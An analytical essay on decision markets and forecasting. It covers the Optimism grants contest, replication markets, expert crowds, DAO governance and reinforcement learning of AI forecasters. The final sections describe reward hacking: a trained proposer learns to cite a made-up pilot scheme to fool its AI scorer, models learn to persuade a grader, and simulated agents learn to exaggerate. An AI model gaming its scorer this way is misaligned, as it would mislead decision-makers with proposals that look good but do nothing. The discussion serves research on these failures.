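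When someone such as the site manager has both information about the outcome and influence over it, the council can try to get the information by requiring her to publish progress reports that other people can trade on. It could also let her bet that the work will finish on time but not that it will be late, so that she gains only from doing her job well. Because she couldn't profit from bad news, prices would reflect problems later than they could have, but that is probably acceptable for a bet on a building schedule. A councillor shouldn't trade in either direction, since any position would give her a financial interest in her own vote.

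## What trials and experiments have found

In trials so far, forecasters have usually been better at ranking options than at estimating the size of their effects. A correct ranking is enough for a council that has already decided to build something. If it might build nothing, it also needs roughly accurate estimates of size, or it will pay for schemes that aren't worth their cost. How useful the forecasts are also depends on the alternative, since a market that beats a lottery may still be no better than an email survey.

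### The Optimism grants contest

Optimism runs a family of linked blockchains and gives grants to software projects that attract deposits to them. A committee called the Grants Council normally chooses the projects. In March 2025 the Grants Council and a decision market each picked five from the same list of 22, and each pick would earn a project 100,000 of Optimism's own tokens. Traders in the market estimated how much each project's deposits would grow between 20 March and 12 June if it received a grant. They bet with play money, and Optimism promised token rewards to the best of them. The average price over the last 24 hours set the market's ranking:

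| Project | Market's forecast of growth | Market's rank | Grants Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

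The two lists of five had two projects in common. That is weak evidence of agreement, because two lists chosen at random would share at least two projects about 31% of the time.

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that deposits at the market's five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits at the Grants Council's top five. The lists shared two projects, so the comparison is between three projects and three others. Most of the market's lead came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the Grants Council's top five by one point. With two more points, it would have been on both lists, and most of that lead would have disappeared.

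The market picked the two projects with the largest growth. A random draw of five of the 22 projects would include both only about 4% of the time, so this is some evidence of skill. But it is easy to find an impressive fact after the results are in, and the market also picked the worst performer on either list. Optimism concluded that the market did at least as well as the Grants Council. With so few projects, the market could also be somewhat worse than the Council at choosing projects and have been lucky with one of them.

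The market's growth forecasts were far too high. The forecasts for its five picks add up to $239 million, but a commenter on the results put their actual growth at about $31 million. Optimism reported that the forecasts were about $200 million too high. Choosing the projects with the highest forecasts explains only part of the error, because the market overestimated growth across all the projects and even predicted more growth than the projects had predicted for themselves.

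The starting price may better explain the high forecasts. According to one participant, every project's market opened at a forecast of $50 million, and the ten highest forecasts ended between $37 million and $59 million. Traders had only play money to lose, so they may not have bothered to fully correct an absurdly high forecast.

Rocket Pool, the market's first choice and the Grants Council's second, ended with no deposits under the contest's definition, which counted only deposits in Rocket Pool's own software. Rocket Pool issues a token that people can deposit in other projects' software, and it apparently planned to encourage that. One delegate involved in the Grants Council's vote complained that two of the council's selections could not gain deposits under the rules. Neither the traders nor the Grants Council seem to have noticed the problem in time, although the trading screen showed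 the definition.

### Bots, coordination and the Grants Council's objections

Free play money attracted fake accounts. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters who made 5,898 trades. Almost nine in ten had never taken part in Optimism's decisions before. These newcomers started with 50 play tokens each, while people with a record in the community got more.

Real people could also distort the result. Participants wrote on Optimism's forum that teams could easily coordinate bets on their own project. One trader who had started with 100 tokens realised that selling his holding in one project would change the top five, and hesitated. Polynomial and the sixth-placed project, Silo, were both forecast to grow by about $41 million, and Polynomial's forecast was only about $36,000 higher. Optimism thinks strategic trading may have affected the prices, but it hasn't shown that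 anyone won a grant this way.

The Grants Council objected to the comparison itself. It normally examines how an applicant would spend a grant, but the delegate said it had received little more than names on a spreadsheet. He had left some of his voting slots blank, and suggested that a random draw from the list would have been a better comparison. An Optimism organiser replied that the council could have run its normal application process, and that the foundation had advised it to do so. If it chose not to, the contest compared the market with a committee that was making less than its usual effort.

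In a discussion of Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, another critic from the Grants Council argued that most of the growth came from rising prices. If people have deposited 10,000 units of a cryptocurrency and its price goes from $2,000 to $2,500, the deposits' value rises by $5 million although nobody has added anything. Balancer & Beets' deposits fell when measured in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The Grants Council had marked it down for using its grant tokens inefficiently. The traders were asked to forecast in dollars, but a ranking by dollars may be a poor guide to which grants do the most good.

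Even new deposits might have arrived without a grant. Participants predicted each project's growth "if they receive 100K OP" but not its growth without the grant, so a project that was growing anyway could get a high forecast. One participant noticed that he was betting on each project as a whole because he knew little about how it would use the money. This favoured mature projects, which may have needed a grant least.

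To check whether the market's grants had made a difference, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compares projects on either side of the funding cut-off, assuming that luck decided which side the closest ones fell on. Funded projects seemed to grow faster afterwards. When the analysis allowed for each project's earlier growth, the difference was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Earlier trends seem to explain most of the original difference.

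This doesn't show that the grants were useless. The analysis's 8,514 daily figures come from only 22 projects. It also treats 17 projects as unfunded, although five of them, including Silo, got grants of the same size from the Grants Council. If those grants helped, the market's grants would look less effective than they were.

In a follow-up in July 2025, the foundation behind Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, offered $100,000 to one of four lending projects. This time, traders used real money and forecast each project's deposits both with and without the grant, which went to the project with the largest difference between the two forecasts. Geer (2025), writing for the foundation, reports that 29 forecasters traded about $70,000 and chose Morpho. Its deposits averaged $207 million over the next 30 days, 11.8% more than expected.

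That is much closer than Optimism's forecasts, though a total is easier to predict than a change because part of the total already exists when trading starts. The result also tests only one of the eight forecasts. Nobody knows how Morpho would have done without the grant, or how the other three would have done with it, so the pilot can't show that Morpho was the right choice.

### A market that chose which experiments to repeat

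Many published findings in social science fail when other researchers repeat the experiment. Repeating every experiment would cost too much, so researchers have to choose which ones to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade contracts on 41 online experiments published in one journal between 2015 and 2018. Each contract paid out if a repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

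The traders knew beforehand that the researchers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in the middle. Each of those 17 therefore had a 2/17 chance of being repeated, so the researchers multiplied payouts on the two drawn by 8.5 to compensate. This applied the method of dividing a payment by the action's probability to a market with real money.

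| Group | Repeated | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 10 (83%) |
| Random draw | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| All | 26 | 14 (54%) |

The market's top 12 of these 26 experiments included ten successes, while a random selection of 12 would be expected to include between six and seven. Pairing each experiment in the top 12 with each one in the bottom 12 gives 144 pairs, and in 88 of them only one experiment was successful. The successful experiment had the higher price in 80 of those 88 pairs, or 91%. This figure would probably be lower for two experiments from the middle of the list, because traders felt surest about those at the top and bottom.

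The average market price was also close to the actual success rate. Across the 26 experiments, the price averaged 58.5 cents on the dollar, implying a 58.5% chance of success, and 54% of the experiments succeeded. With only 26 results, the market's prices could still be off by 15 or 20 percentage points on average.

A simple poll did nearly as well as the market. Before trading, the traders had stated their own probabilities for each experiment. The averages of these correlated with the results at 0.48, compared with 0.51 for the market prices. The poll's Brier score was 0.202 and the market's was 0.188 (lower is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving every experiment a 54% chance would have scored 0.248. Most of the information in the market prices was therefore already in the poll, so a council that can't recruit traders may not lose much by polling people instead.

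The ranking's accuracy also depended heavily on how success was defined. Holzmeister and colleagues tried a second definition, under which a repeat succeeded if its effect fell within the range expected from the original result. By that standard, six of the top 12 and nine of the bottom 12 succeeded. Small, imprecise experiments produce a wide range, so their repeats pass this test more easily. The traders hadn't tried to predict this outcome, so it would be unfair to fault them for it. But an organiser who used their prices to predict it would have done no better than chance.

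The repeated experiments also produced effects that were, on average, 45% as large as the originals. Journals prefer to publish striking results, so published effects are subject to the same winner's curse as the highest forecast among many proposals. If a council uses a published effect as its forecast for a scheme, the actual effect will probably be much smaller.

Prediction markets can be accurate for one set of experiments and not for another. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) compares two earlier markets on whether experiments would replicate. The first predicted 20 of 22 results correctly, but the second predicted only 10 of 19, about as good as a coin toss. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016), and nobody has explained it.

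The replication market also avoided some of the hardest problems. Repeating an experiment doesn't change whether its finding was true, so a conditional price couldn't be confused with the effect of the action. Probably few traders cared much which experiments the researchers chose. A market on a proposed road would face both problems, because building the road would affect the outcomes being forecast and a contractor who wanted the work would care about the decision.

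### How well experts rank policies

Randomised trials with several treatments can test causal forecasts properly, because researchers try every option and see all the results. Nicholas Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used seven such trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Before the results came out, 863 academic experts made 9,295 forecasts of the treatments' effects, which Otis checked on 161 pairs of policies.

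One pair came from a Swedish trial on COVID-19 vaccination. Paying people about $24 to get vaccinated raised the vaccination rate by just over four percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7, which could have been chance. Fifty-two experts had forecast both effects. To see how crowds of different sizes would have done, Otis drew thousands of random groups from these experts, averaged each group's forecasts and checked which policy came out ahead. He did the same for the other trials:

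| Who forecasts | Right about the Swedish pair | Right about all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| One expert | 55% | 65% |
| Ten experts | 95% | 82% |
| Thirty experts | Nearly 100% | 86% |

The jump from 55% to 95% is larger than a majority vote would produce. If 11 people who are each right 55% of the time voted, the majority would be right only about 63% of the time. Averaging did better, presumably because the experts who favoured payments expected them to win by a lot, while those who favoured information expected a small difference. A vote ignores the size of these differences. An organiser comparing policies should therefore ask forecasters how large each effect will be, even if she only wants to rank the policies.

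Groups of 30 were right 92% of the time on pairs of policies whose trial results differed fairly clearly. They made mistakes more often when the two policies were nearly equal or the trial results didn't show which was better, and those mistakes usually matter less.

If the better of two schemes is worth $400,000 a year more than the other, choosing by coin toss loses $200,000 a year on average. Asking one expert with a 65% chance of being right reduces the expected loss to $140,000, and asking thirty, with an 86% chance of being right collectively, reduces it to $56,000. Thirty short surveys cost far less than the $84,000 a year saved by asking thirty experts instead of one.

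The 161 pairs aren't independent tests, though, because a crowd that overestimates one treatment may misjudge every pair that includes it. The crowds for each trial also came from the same group of experts, so there are only seven groups and seven trials. Individual experts' accuracy varied a lot between trials, and a council can't know in advance which trial its own problem resembles. Experts were right only about half the time on ways to encourage mask-wearing in the United States, but they did quite well on psychotherapy and cash payments in rural Kenya.

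Larger collections of forecasts have given similar results. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict how much effort people would put into a task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. If the forecasts and results roughly follow normal distributions, choosing the incentive with the highest forecast would achieve about 77% of the gain from knowing the best one in advance. Some of the differences in effort were probably easy to predict, because some incentives paid more than others.

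DellaVigna and Pope found that the experts predicted the results more accurately than students and online workers did, but were no better at ranking the incentives. A council that only wants a ranking may do as well by asking residents as by asking professors, provided it asks enough residents.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers all 100 projects posted on a forecasting website for social scientists between 2020 and 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted the results quite well. The Optimism contest showed a similar pattern, but the evidence here is much better. A council could use such forecasts to choose between A and B, but would need to reduce the predicted effects before deciding whether A is worth the money.

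The same study found that people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, and that expertise in the field didn't help. A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly did better than others. So the council should give extra weight to people whose earlier forecasts were accurate, rather than to whoever sounds surest or to the road engineer merely because the question is about roads.

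These were surveys with no decision at stake. They show that people can know which policy will work better, but not that they would say so if their answer decided who got the contract.

### Language models that predict experiments

A language model can forecast a hundred trials in an afternoon, without the time needed to recruit a panel of experts. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reviews research on such forecasts. In a 2024 study, the older model GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects across a wide range of social science experiments, in many cases more reliably than human experts. Some of those experiments were unpublished, so their results are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. In other research, language models could predict the results of economic field experiments but were less reliable when gender,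 ethnicity or social norms were involved.

Training a language model on past experiments seems to help it predict how people will answer in new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. They trained a fairly small model to predict individual answers, then tested it on studies it hadn't seen. After training, its predicted spread of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

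A model can produce a realistic spread of answers and still get the effect of an action wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026), a reply to this kind of research, makes that objection in its title. Suppose a city tests a discount letter, and 40% of people without the letter buy a bus pass, compared with 44% of people with it. A model that predicts 42% for both groups is only two points off for each, but it misses the effect completely. Another model predicts 50% and 54%, which is ten points too high for each group but gives the correct four-point effect. A council deciding whether to send the letters should prefer the second model, though it would do worse on a test of realism.

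For now, the safest way to use a model is probably to screen ideas before anyone runs an experiment, as Kolluri and colleagues suggest. A model could help cut 100 bus proposals to 20, which human forecasters could then review. If the model ranks proposals badly, the council loses some good ideas but doesn't build anything based on the model's ranking alone. The council should also have people forecast a few randomly chosen rejected proposals to find out what the model is missing.

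### Binding markets in organisations that have a token

Public bodies have shown little interest in these methods. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes in Asterisk (2026) that Metaculus has tried questions of the form "if policy X happens, what will outcome Y be?" but that the people who use forecasts haven't adopted them. Most organisations that let market prices determine their decisions are in cryptocurrency.

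The organisations that use these markets are usually decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO's members pool money on a blockchain and make decisions through rules written in software. They own tokens, which people can trade much like shares. In *Futarchy, Today*, Hajjar (2024) distinguishes two ways DAOs can use markets. His company, Butter, runs contests like Optimism's, in which traders forecast a chosen measure. In the other method, which he associates with MetaDAO, the measure is the price of the DAO's own token.

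Suppose the token costs $10 and someone proposes hiring a developer for $200,000. The software opens two markets in the token, a "pass" market where trades count only if the proposal passes and a "fail" market where trades count only if it fails. After a few days, the software compares the average price in each. If the token averaged $10.30 in the "pass" market and $10.00 in the "fail" market, the proposal passes and the software releases the money. It then reverses the "fail" trades and completes the "pass" trades, so a trader who bought at $10.30 now owns ordinary tokens.

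*Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025), citing MetaDAO's documentation, describes a second defence against brief attacks, used alongside averaging, which limits how much the recorded price can change in each update. Suppose someone pushes the "pass" price from $10 to $20 for one hour of a three-day market. With a limit of 5 cents an hour, the average would rise by less than a tenth of a cent, compared with 14 cents without the limit. But the limit would also delay the response to real news, so a justified rise of $1 would take 20 hours to be fully recorded. Proposers may also have to put up money for traders to trade against, which deters frivolous proposals and makes prices harder to manipulate.

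Token price is an unusually convenient outcome to forecast. The council's traders have to wait a year for an injury count, and someone has to publish the count and rule on disputes. A token trader has to wait only until the vote, because the market price of her tokens already reflects what other people expect in later years. Nobody has to define success or settle the question. The members also mostly want the price to go up, so they don't have to agree on how to weigh several goals. A city has no equivalent measure. House prices are perhaps the closest, but they can rise simply because the city has stopped building homes.

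Nobody compares the token price with a later fact, so traders can all be wrong for years without the error appearing in the record. Passing a proposal may also reveal good news about the organisation, as with the city that approved monuments in good times, in which case the "pass" price will be too high. For small organisations, the token price may be mostly noise. *Futarchy in decentralized science* rejects token price as a measure for young research organisations because few people trade their tokens and prices follow sentiment in the wider cryptocurrency market.

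By October 2026, such markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. Galaxy is an investment firm that does business in cryptocurrency, so it stands to gain if the idea looks popular. The total measures adoption. It doesn't show whether the markets choose better than a vote would, because each proposal either passes or fails and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

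These organisations could find out by reversing a small share of their decisions at random, as Hanson suggests, but they would need to make many decisions. Suppose the token's price typically moves by 5% in a day for unrelated reasons, and a good proposal raises it by 1%. To measure that effect with a standard error of half a percentage point, an organisation would need about 100 reversed decisions. If it reversed one in 20 approvals, its market would have to approve 2,000 proposals.

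### A simulation with no market and a game with seven rounds

*Futarchy in decentralized science* also tries to show that markets would have agreed with past votes. For each of ten proposals from VitaDAO, an organisation that funds research on ageing, the researchers estimated a value if the proposal passed and a value if it failed. They then assumed that a market would choose the option with the higher value. In all ten cases, this matched the members' decision.

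The agreement was almost guaranteed, because nobody traded and the researchers set the values themselves after the votes. They work in the same field and knew how the votes had gone. They based the value for passing on what had happened, while the value for failing was a cautious guess, often zero. For example, members narrowly approved funding for a company called Fission Pharma, with 51.6% in favour. The company was founded, so passing got a value of 1 and failing got 0. Traders in a real market would have had to price the proposal before anyone knew whether the company would be founded, and their prices might well have favoured rejecting it. The method also needs an observed result for passing, which a rejected proposal can't provide, so it can't show whether a market would have approved good proposals that members rejected. The researchers themselves say the result is descriptive and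 doesn't validate market-based decisions.

People traded on Manifold to choose its moves in a rock-paper-scissors match against a user called Tumbles. Before each round, Tumbles chose his move and sent it to a third person so he couldn't change it later. Traders then bet, for each of the three possible moves, on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move. Manifold played the move with the highest price and cancelled the bets on the other two. It won the match by four rounds to three.

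Two players who choose at random each win such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence that the traders knew anything. Telling a true 60% success rate from 50% would take about 100 rounds, not counting ties. Like the two-coin market on the same site, the match used play money and attracted people who were interested in the method itself. Tumbles could bet too, as long as he stopped 12 hours before the end of a round. He knew his own move and wanted the traders to lose, so he could have tried to mislead them with his bets. One match can't show whether that works, but running fifty more would take little effort.

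## Using prices and resolved questions as rewards for AI systems

Few people answer enough forecasting questions to learn much from how they resolve, but developers can train an AI model on ten thousand resolved questions. They can train it as a forecaster by rewarding accurate probabilities, or as a proposer by rewarding it for suggesting actions that forecasters rate highly.

Most published work is about training AI systems to forecast, and good results there don't show that training them to propose actions would work. A forecaster that gives a poor probability tends to lose reward when the question resolves. But a proposer gains reward if it describes a bad road scheme so persuasively that the scorer gives it a 90% chance of success, and nobody discovers the mistake unless the city builds the scheme.

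### How a model learns from resolved questions

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied it to questions from Polymarket. One version of their training loop works like this:

1. A program takes a resolved question, picks a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and collects news headlines from before that date.
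2. The model reads the question and the headlines and writes four answers, each with some reasoning and a probability.
3. The program gives each answer a reward of minus its Brier score.
4. It subtracts the average of the four rewards. Answers that did better than average become more likely in future, and the others become less likely.
5. The program moves on to the next question in date order. It uses each question only once, because otherwise the model would memorise the outcomes.

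Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model's four answers are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The table shows how far each reward is from the average of the four:

| Answer | If the event happens | If it does not | On average | On average, after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
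| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

Whenever the event happens, the loop reinforces 80% most, which is too high. Over many such questions the effect of chance averages out, and the loop reinforces 70% most. The last column shows the results under GRPO, a popular method that also divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards. Dividing enlarges the bonus for 80% when the event happens, because the four rewards are close together, and shrinks the penalty when it doesn't, because they are far apart. The model therefore learns to be overconfident even though the Brier score is proper.

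Turtel and colleagues saw this in their GRPO model, which, without other safeguards, put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When they left out the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. They then added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, which reduced both problems.

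### Outcomes or prices as the target

The program could also reward the model for matching the market price. An outcome reward depends on how the question resolved, and a price reward on the price before it resolved. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the price is 60 cents. If the model reports *r*, its expected squared error is

against the outcome: (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.21,

against the price: (*r* − 0.6)².

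Training on outcomes therefore moves the model towards 70% on average, training on prices moves it towards 60%, and an equal mix moves it towards 65%. The extra 0.21 comes from luck. A single outcome pulls the model towards 0% or 100%, while the price pulls it less strongly and always towards 60%. The price is also available the same day, but the council would have to wait a year for its injury count.

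Whether prices or outcomes are the better target depends on how many similar questions there are. The average of *n* outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/*n*, while a market that is always ten points too low has a squared error of 0.01. The price is therefore the better target with fewer than 21 similar questions, and the average outcome is better with more. With exactly 21, an equal mix of the two has half the expected squared error of either one alone.

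In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend using prices for events with few similar cases, such as presidential elections, and outcomes for events with many. My arithmetic assumes that the market errs in the same direction each time, as it would with a favourite–longshot bias. If its errors were independent, they would also average out, and prices would be the better target for any number of questions.

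A model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. Lee, Yang and colleagues therefore recommend combining prices and resolved questions as rewards. They describe an earlier system that counted a forecast as correct if it was up to 15 points from the price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% was correct. They also suggest using a later price to score an earlier forecast. If the market on scheme A is at 85% after six months, that price already reflects half the injury count, so the developer can use it as a reward before the question resolves.

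### What training has achieved

The outcome-reward experiments have used models of very different sizes. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model with about 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model run its own searches during training, so that the reward could improve its research as well as its forecasts. The main experiment with price rewards is Levy's (2025) thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, which used very small models.

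| Experiment | Model size | Training questions | Reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 10,000 real, 100,000 generated | Outcome | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Thinking Machines | About 120 billion | About 10,000 | Outcome | Metaculus score from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion | 2,113 | Outcome, including searches | Calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 |
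| Levy | 1.5 billion | 512 | Price | Agreement with prices from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better) |

On 1,265 test questions, the model that Turtel and colleagues trained scored 0.190, slightly better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model's score comes from combining seven answers to each question. A single answer from a model trained only on the real questions scored 0.199, so adding 100,000 generated questions and combining answers together improved the score only a little. Simulated bets of one contract per question made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that the price doesn't reflect, but the simulation assumed that the bets wouldn't move the price.

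Mantic's scale gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. The trained model scored slightly higher than the best general models it was compared with. Training raised its score by seven points when it had Mantic's research and tools, but by only three without them, so good information seems to make training more effective. However, the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. Training on later news could have taught the model how some test questions turned out. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Turtel and colleagues avoided the risk by testing only on dates after the last training question had resolved.

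The model trained by Afifi and colleagues scored 0.254 on 265 test questions (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, and well behind the crowd's 0.189. It did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256, and cost about 5% as much. The researchers made the test hard by leaving out questions that the market had nearly settled, and the models couldn't see the prices. Training improved the model's calibration, cut its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly all.

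After training, Levy's small models estimated market prices more accurately than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored −0.62. This shows that they learned to estimate a price from a short news summary, but not that they can predict events. Their estimates also followed the summary even when it was wrong. When one summary wrongly implied that an Israel–Iran ceasefire had already broken down by the deadline, a trained model estimated 100% while the market was below 1%.

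To test how much luck slows learning, Levy used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model learned from the exact answers. Another saw only 0 or 100, chosen at random, with the answer as the percentage chance of 100. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%, no better than a model rewarded only for its formatting. In a separate attempt, models trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy later wrote that these outcome experiments were weaker because they had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The larger experiments succeeded with outcomes, so most likely a few hundred outcomes are too few.

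Developers who need more questions can generate them from the news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that, after training on such questions, an 8-billion-parameter model forecasted as well as the untrained version of the model that Mantic used.

### Rewarding the reasoning behind a forecast

Rewards based on outcomes can favor a lucky guess and punish sound reasoning. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, therefore had a second AI model grade each stage of a forecaster's work without knowing the outcome. The grader gave marks for qualities such as well-aimed searches, reliable evidence and probabilities that followed from that evidence. If the forecaster invented a fact, it lost all its marks for that stage and received a penalty.

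On 126 Polymarket questions, the original model scored 0.221, where lower is better. Adding a tool for condensing its notes and training it on worked examples lowered this to 0.162. Training with grades as rewards then lowered it to 0.147 with one algorithm and 0.160 with another. Either of these last two improvements could be luck, because there were so few questions and all came from one week. The evidence was stronger on 229 questions from ForecastBench, where training with rewards lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151 or 0.176, depending on the algorithm.

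Chai and colleagues had first looked at 150 attempts by AI agents to answer 30 live questions. Agents that made reasoning errors got the outcome right about as often as those that didn't. The researchers conclude that rewarding outcomes is a poor way to teach reasoning. But the result could also mean that the errors they looked for hardly affect accuracy, in which case removing them won't help much. A fluent explanation may not be the real basis for a forecast, either. Xu and colleagues warn that agents can reach conclusions their stated steps don't support. A model graded on its explanations may learn to write what persuades the grader, much as a proposer may write to get a proposal approved.

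### Training a model to propose actions

To train on the bus problem, a model would read a description of the network and write eight proposals. A scorer would then forecast how many percentage points each proposal would add to punctuality. The training program would compare each forecast with the average of the eight and adjust the model so that it is more likely to write proposals like the highest-rated ones. It would repeat this thousands of times.

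A crowd, a market or a forecasting model could score the proposals, but only a model is practical for most of the training, because no crowd would read 100,000 proposals. Good tournament bots cost $1.40 per question, so scoring that many would cost $140,000. A council could train against an AI forecaster and send a few proposals to people as a check.

The closest working examples forecast citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains one model on citation data to judge which research ideas will be influential, then uses its judgments to reward a second model that proposes ideas. The judge kept its advantage when the compared papers had similar topics, dates and authors, so it is less likely to have merely learned to recognise famous laboratories. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model to propose ideas in a similar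 way and tested it with a separate method, comparing its ideas with published ideas that had the same research goal.

Both report that training produced ideas with higher estimated impact, but those estimates are forecasts. To learn whether the ideas were better, somebody would have to carry out random samples of ideas from the trained and untrained models and wait for the citations. Even then, citations are an imperfect measure of whether research was worth doing.

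### Agents that learn in a decision market

A decision market can also train the forecasters who advise on a choice. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates this with a contextual bandit problem. In such a problem, someone repeatedly gets clues about several options, chooses one, and sees only the result of that option.

Each round has two urns, and the decision-maker wants to open one of the "red" type. Two-thirds of the balls in a red-type urn are red, compared with one-third in a blue-type urn. Each simulated agent draws one ball, which only it can see. The agents then take turns revising a shared estimate, for each urn, of the probability that it is red-type. If urn 1 starts at 50% and the first agent draws a red ball from it, that agent should raise the probability to 67%. If the next agent also draws a red ball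 from urn 1, it should raise the probability to 80%.

The decision-maker opens the urn with the higher final probability 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. Each agent's reward is how much its report improves the logarithmic score over the previous report, adjusted by the decision scoring rule from the section on paying forecasters. The agents start with random strategies and adjust them to increase their rewards.

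Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents learned to report almost exactly the right probabilities. They did as well as a single agent that saw every ball, and the larger groups learned faster than that agent. Their choices fell short of the ideal only because of the 10% lottery.

Wang and Pfeiffer then removed the lottery, so that the decision-maker always opened the higher-rated urn. A lone agent still usually learned to report honestly, but it sometimes learned to understate the urn it knew nothing about so that the decision-maker would open the one it had information on. With three agents, the first learned to overstate both urns and took most of the reward. Exaggeration was rewarded because the decision-maker opens an urn only if the later agents' clues are also favourable, so a high report on the opened urn tends to be right. The later agents learned to correct the exaggeration, and the final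 probabilities were about as accurate as with the lottery.

The simulation supports using this payment formula to train several forecasters with private information. It doesn't test a proposer, because the agents couldn't add a third urn or change what was in the first two.

### What optimisation adds to selection

Picking the highest of 100 forecasts produces a winner's curse even when the list of proposals is fixed. Training also changes the list, because a proposer that gets more reward whenever the scorer makes a particular mistake will write more proposals that cause that mistake.

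Suppose 90% of an untrained model's bus proposals would do nothing, and the scorer correctly forecasts no effect. Almost 10% would raise punctuality by 2 points, and the scorer forecasts this correctly too. One proposal in 10,000 would also do nothing, but it cites a successful pilot scheme that never took place, so the scorer forecasts a gain of 5 points.

If the council takes the best of 100 proposals, there is only a 1% chance that they include a fake, so it nearly always gets a real 2 points. Suppose a developer instead trains the model with a common method that rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the training works perfectly, it multiplies the original probability of each proposal by *e*^(λ*F*), where *F* is the forecast and λ is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

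| λ | Good proposals | Fakes | Average forecast | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 64% | 26% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 35% | 63% | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 99% | 5.0 | 0.01 |

The forecasts keep rising while the true effect rises and then collapses, so you couldn't detect the collapse from the forecasts alone. Testing the scorer beforehand wouldn't have helped much either, since it was wrong about only one proposal in 10,000.

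Training against learned rewards has produced the same pattern in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" model stood in for human judgment and another model supplied the reward. As the trained model moved further from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against an AI grader that used a list of criteria. On a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the grader's score kept rising to 72%. After 600 steps, the model was worse than at step 240. On a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

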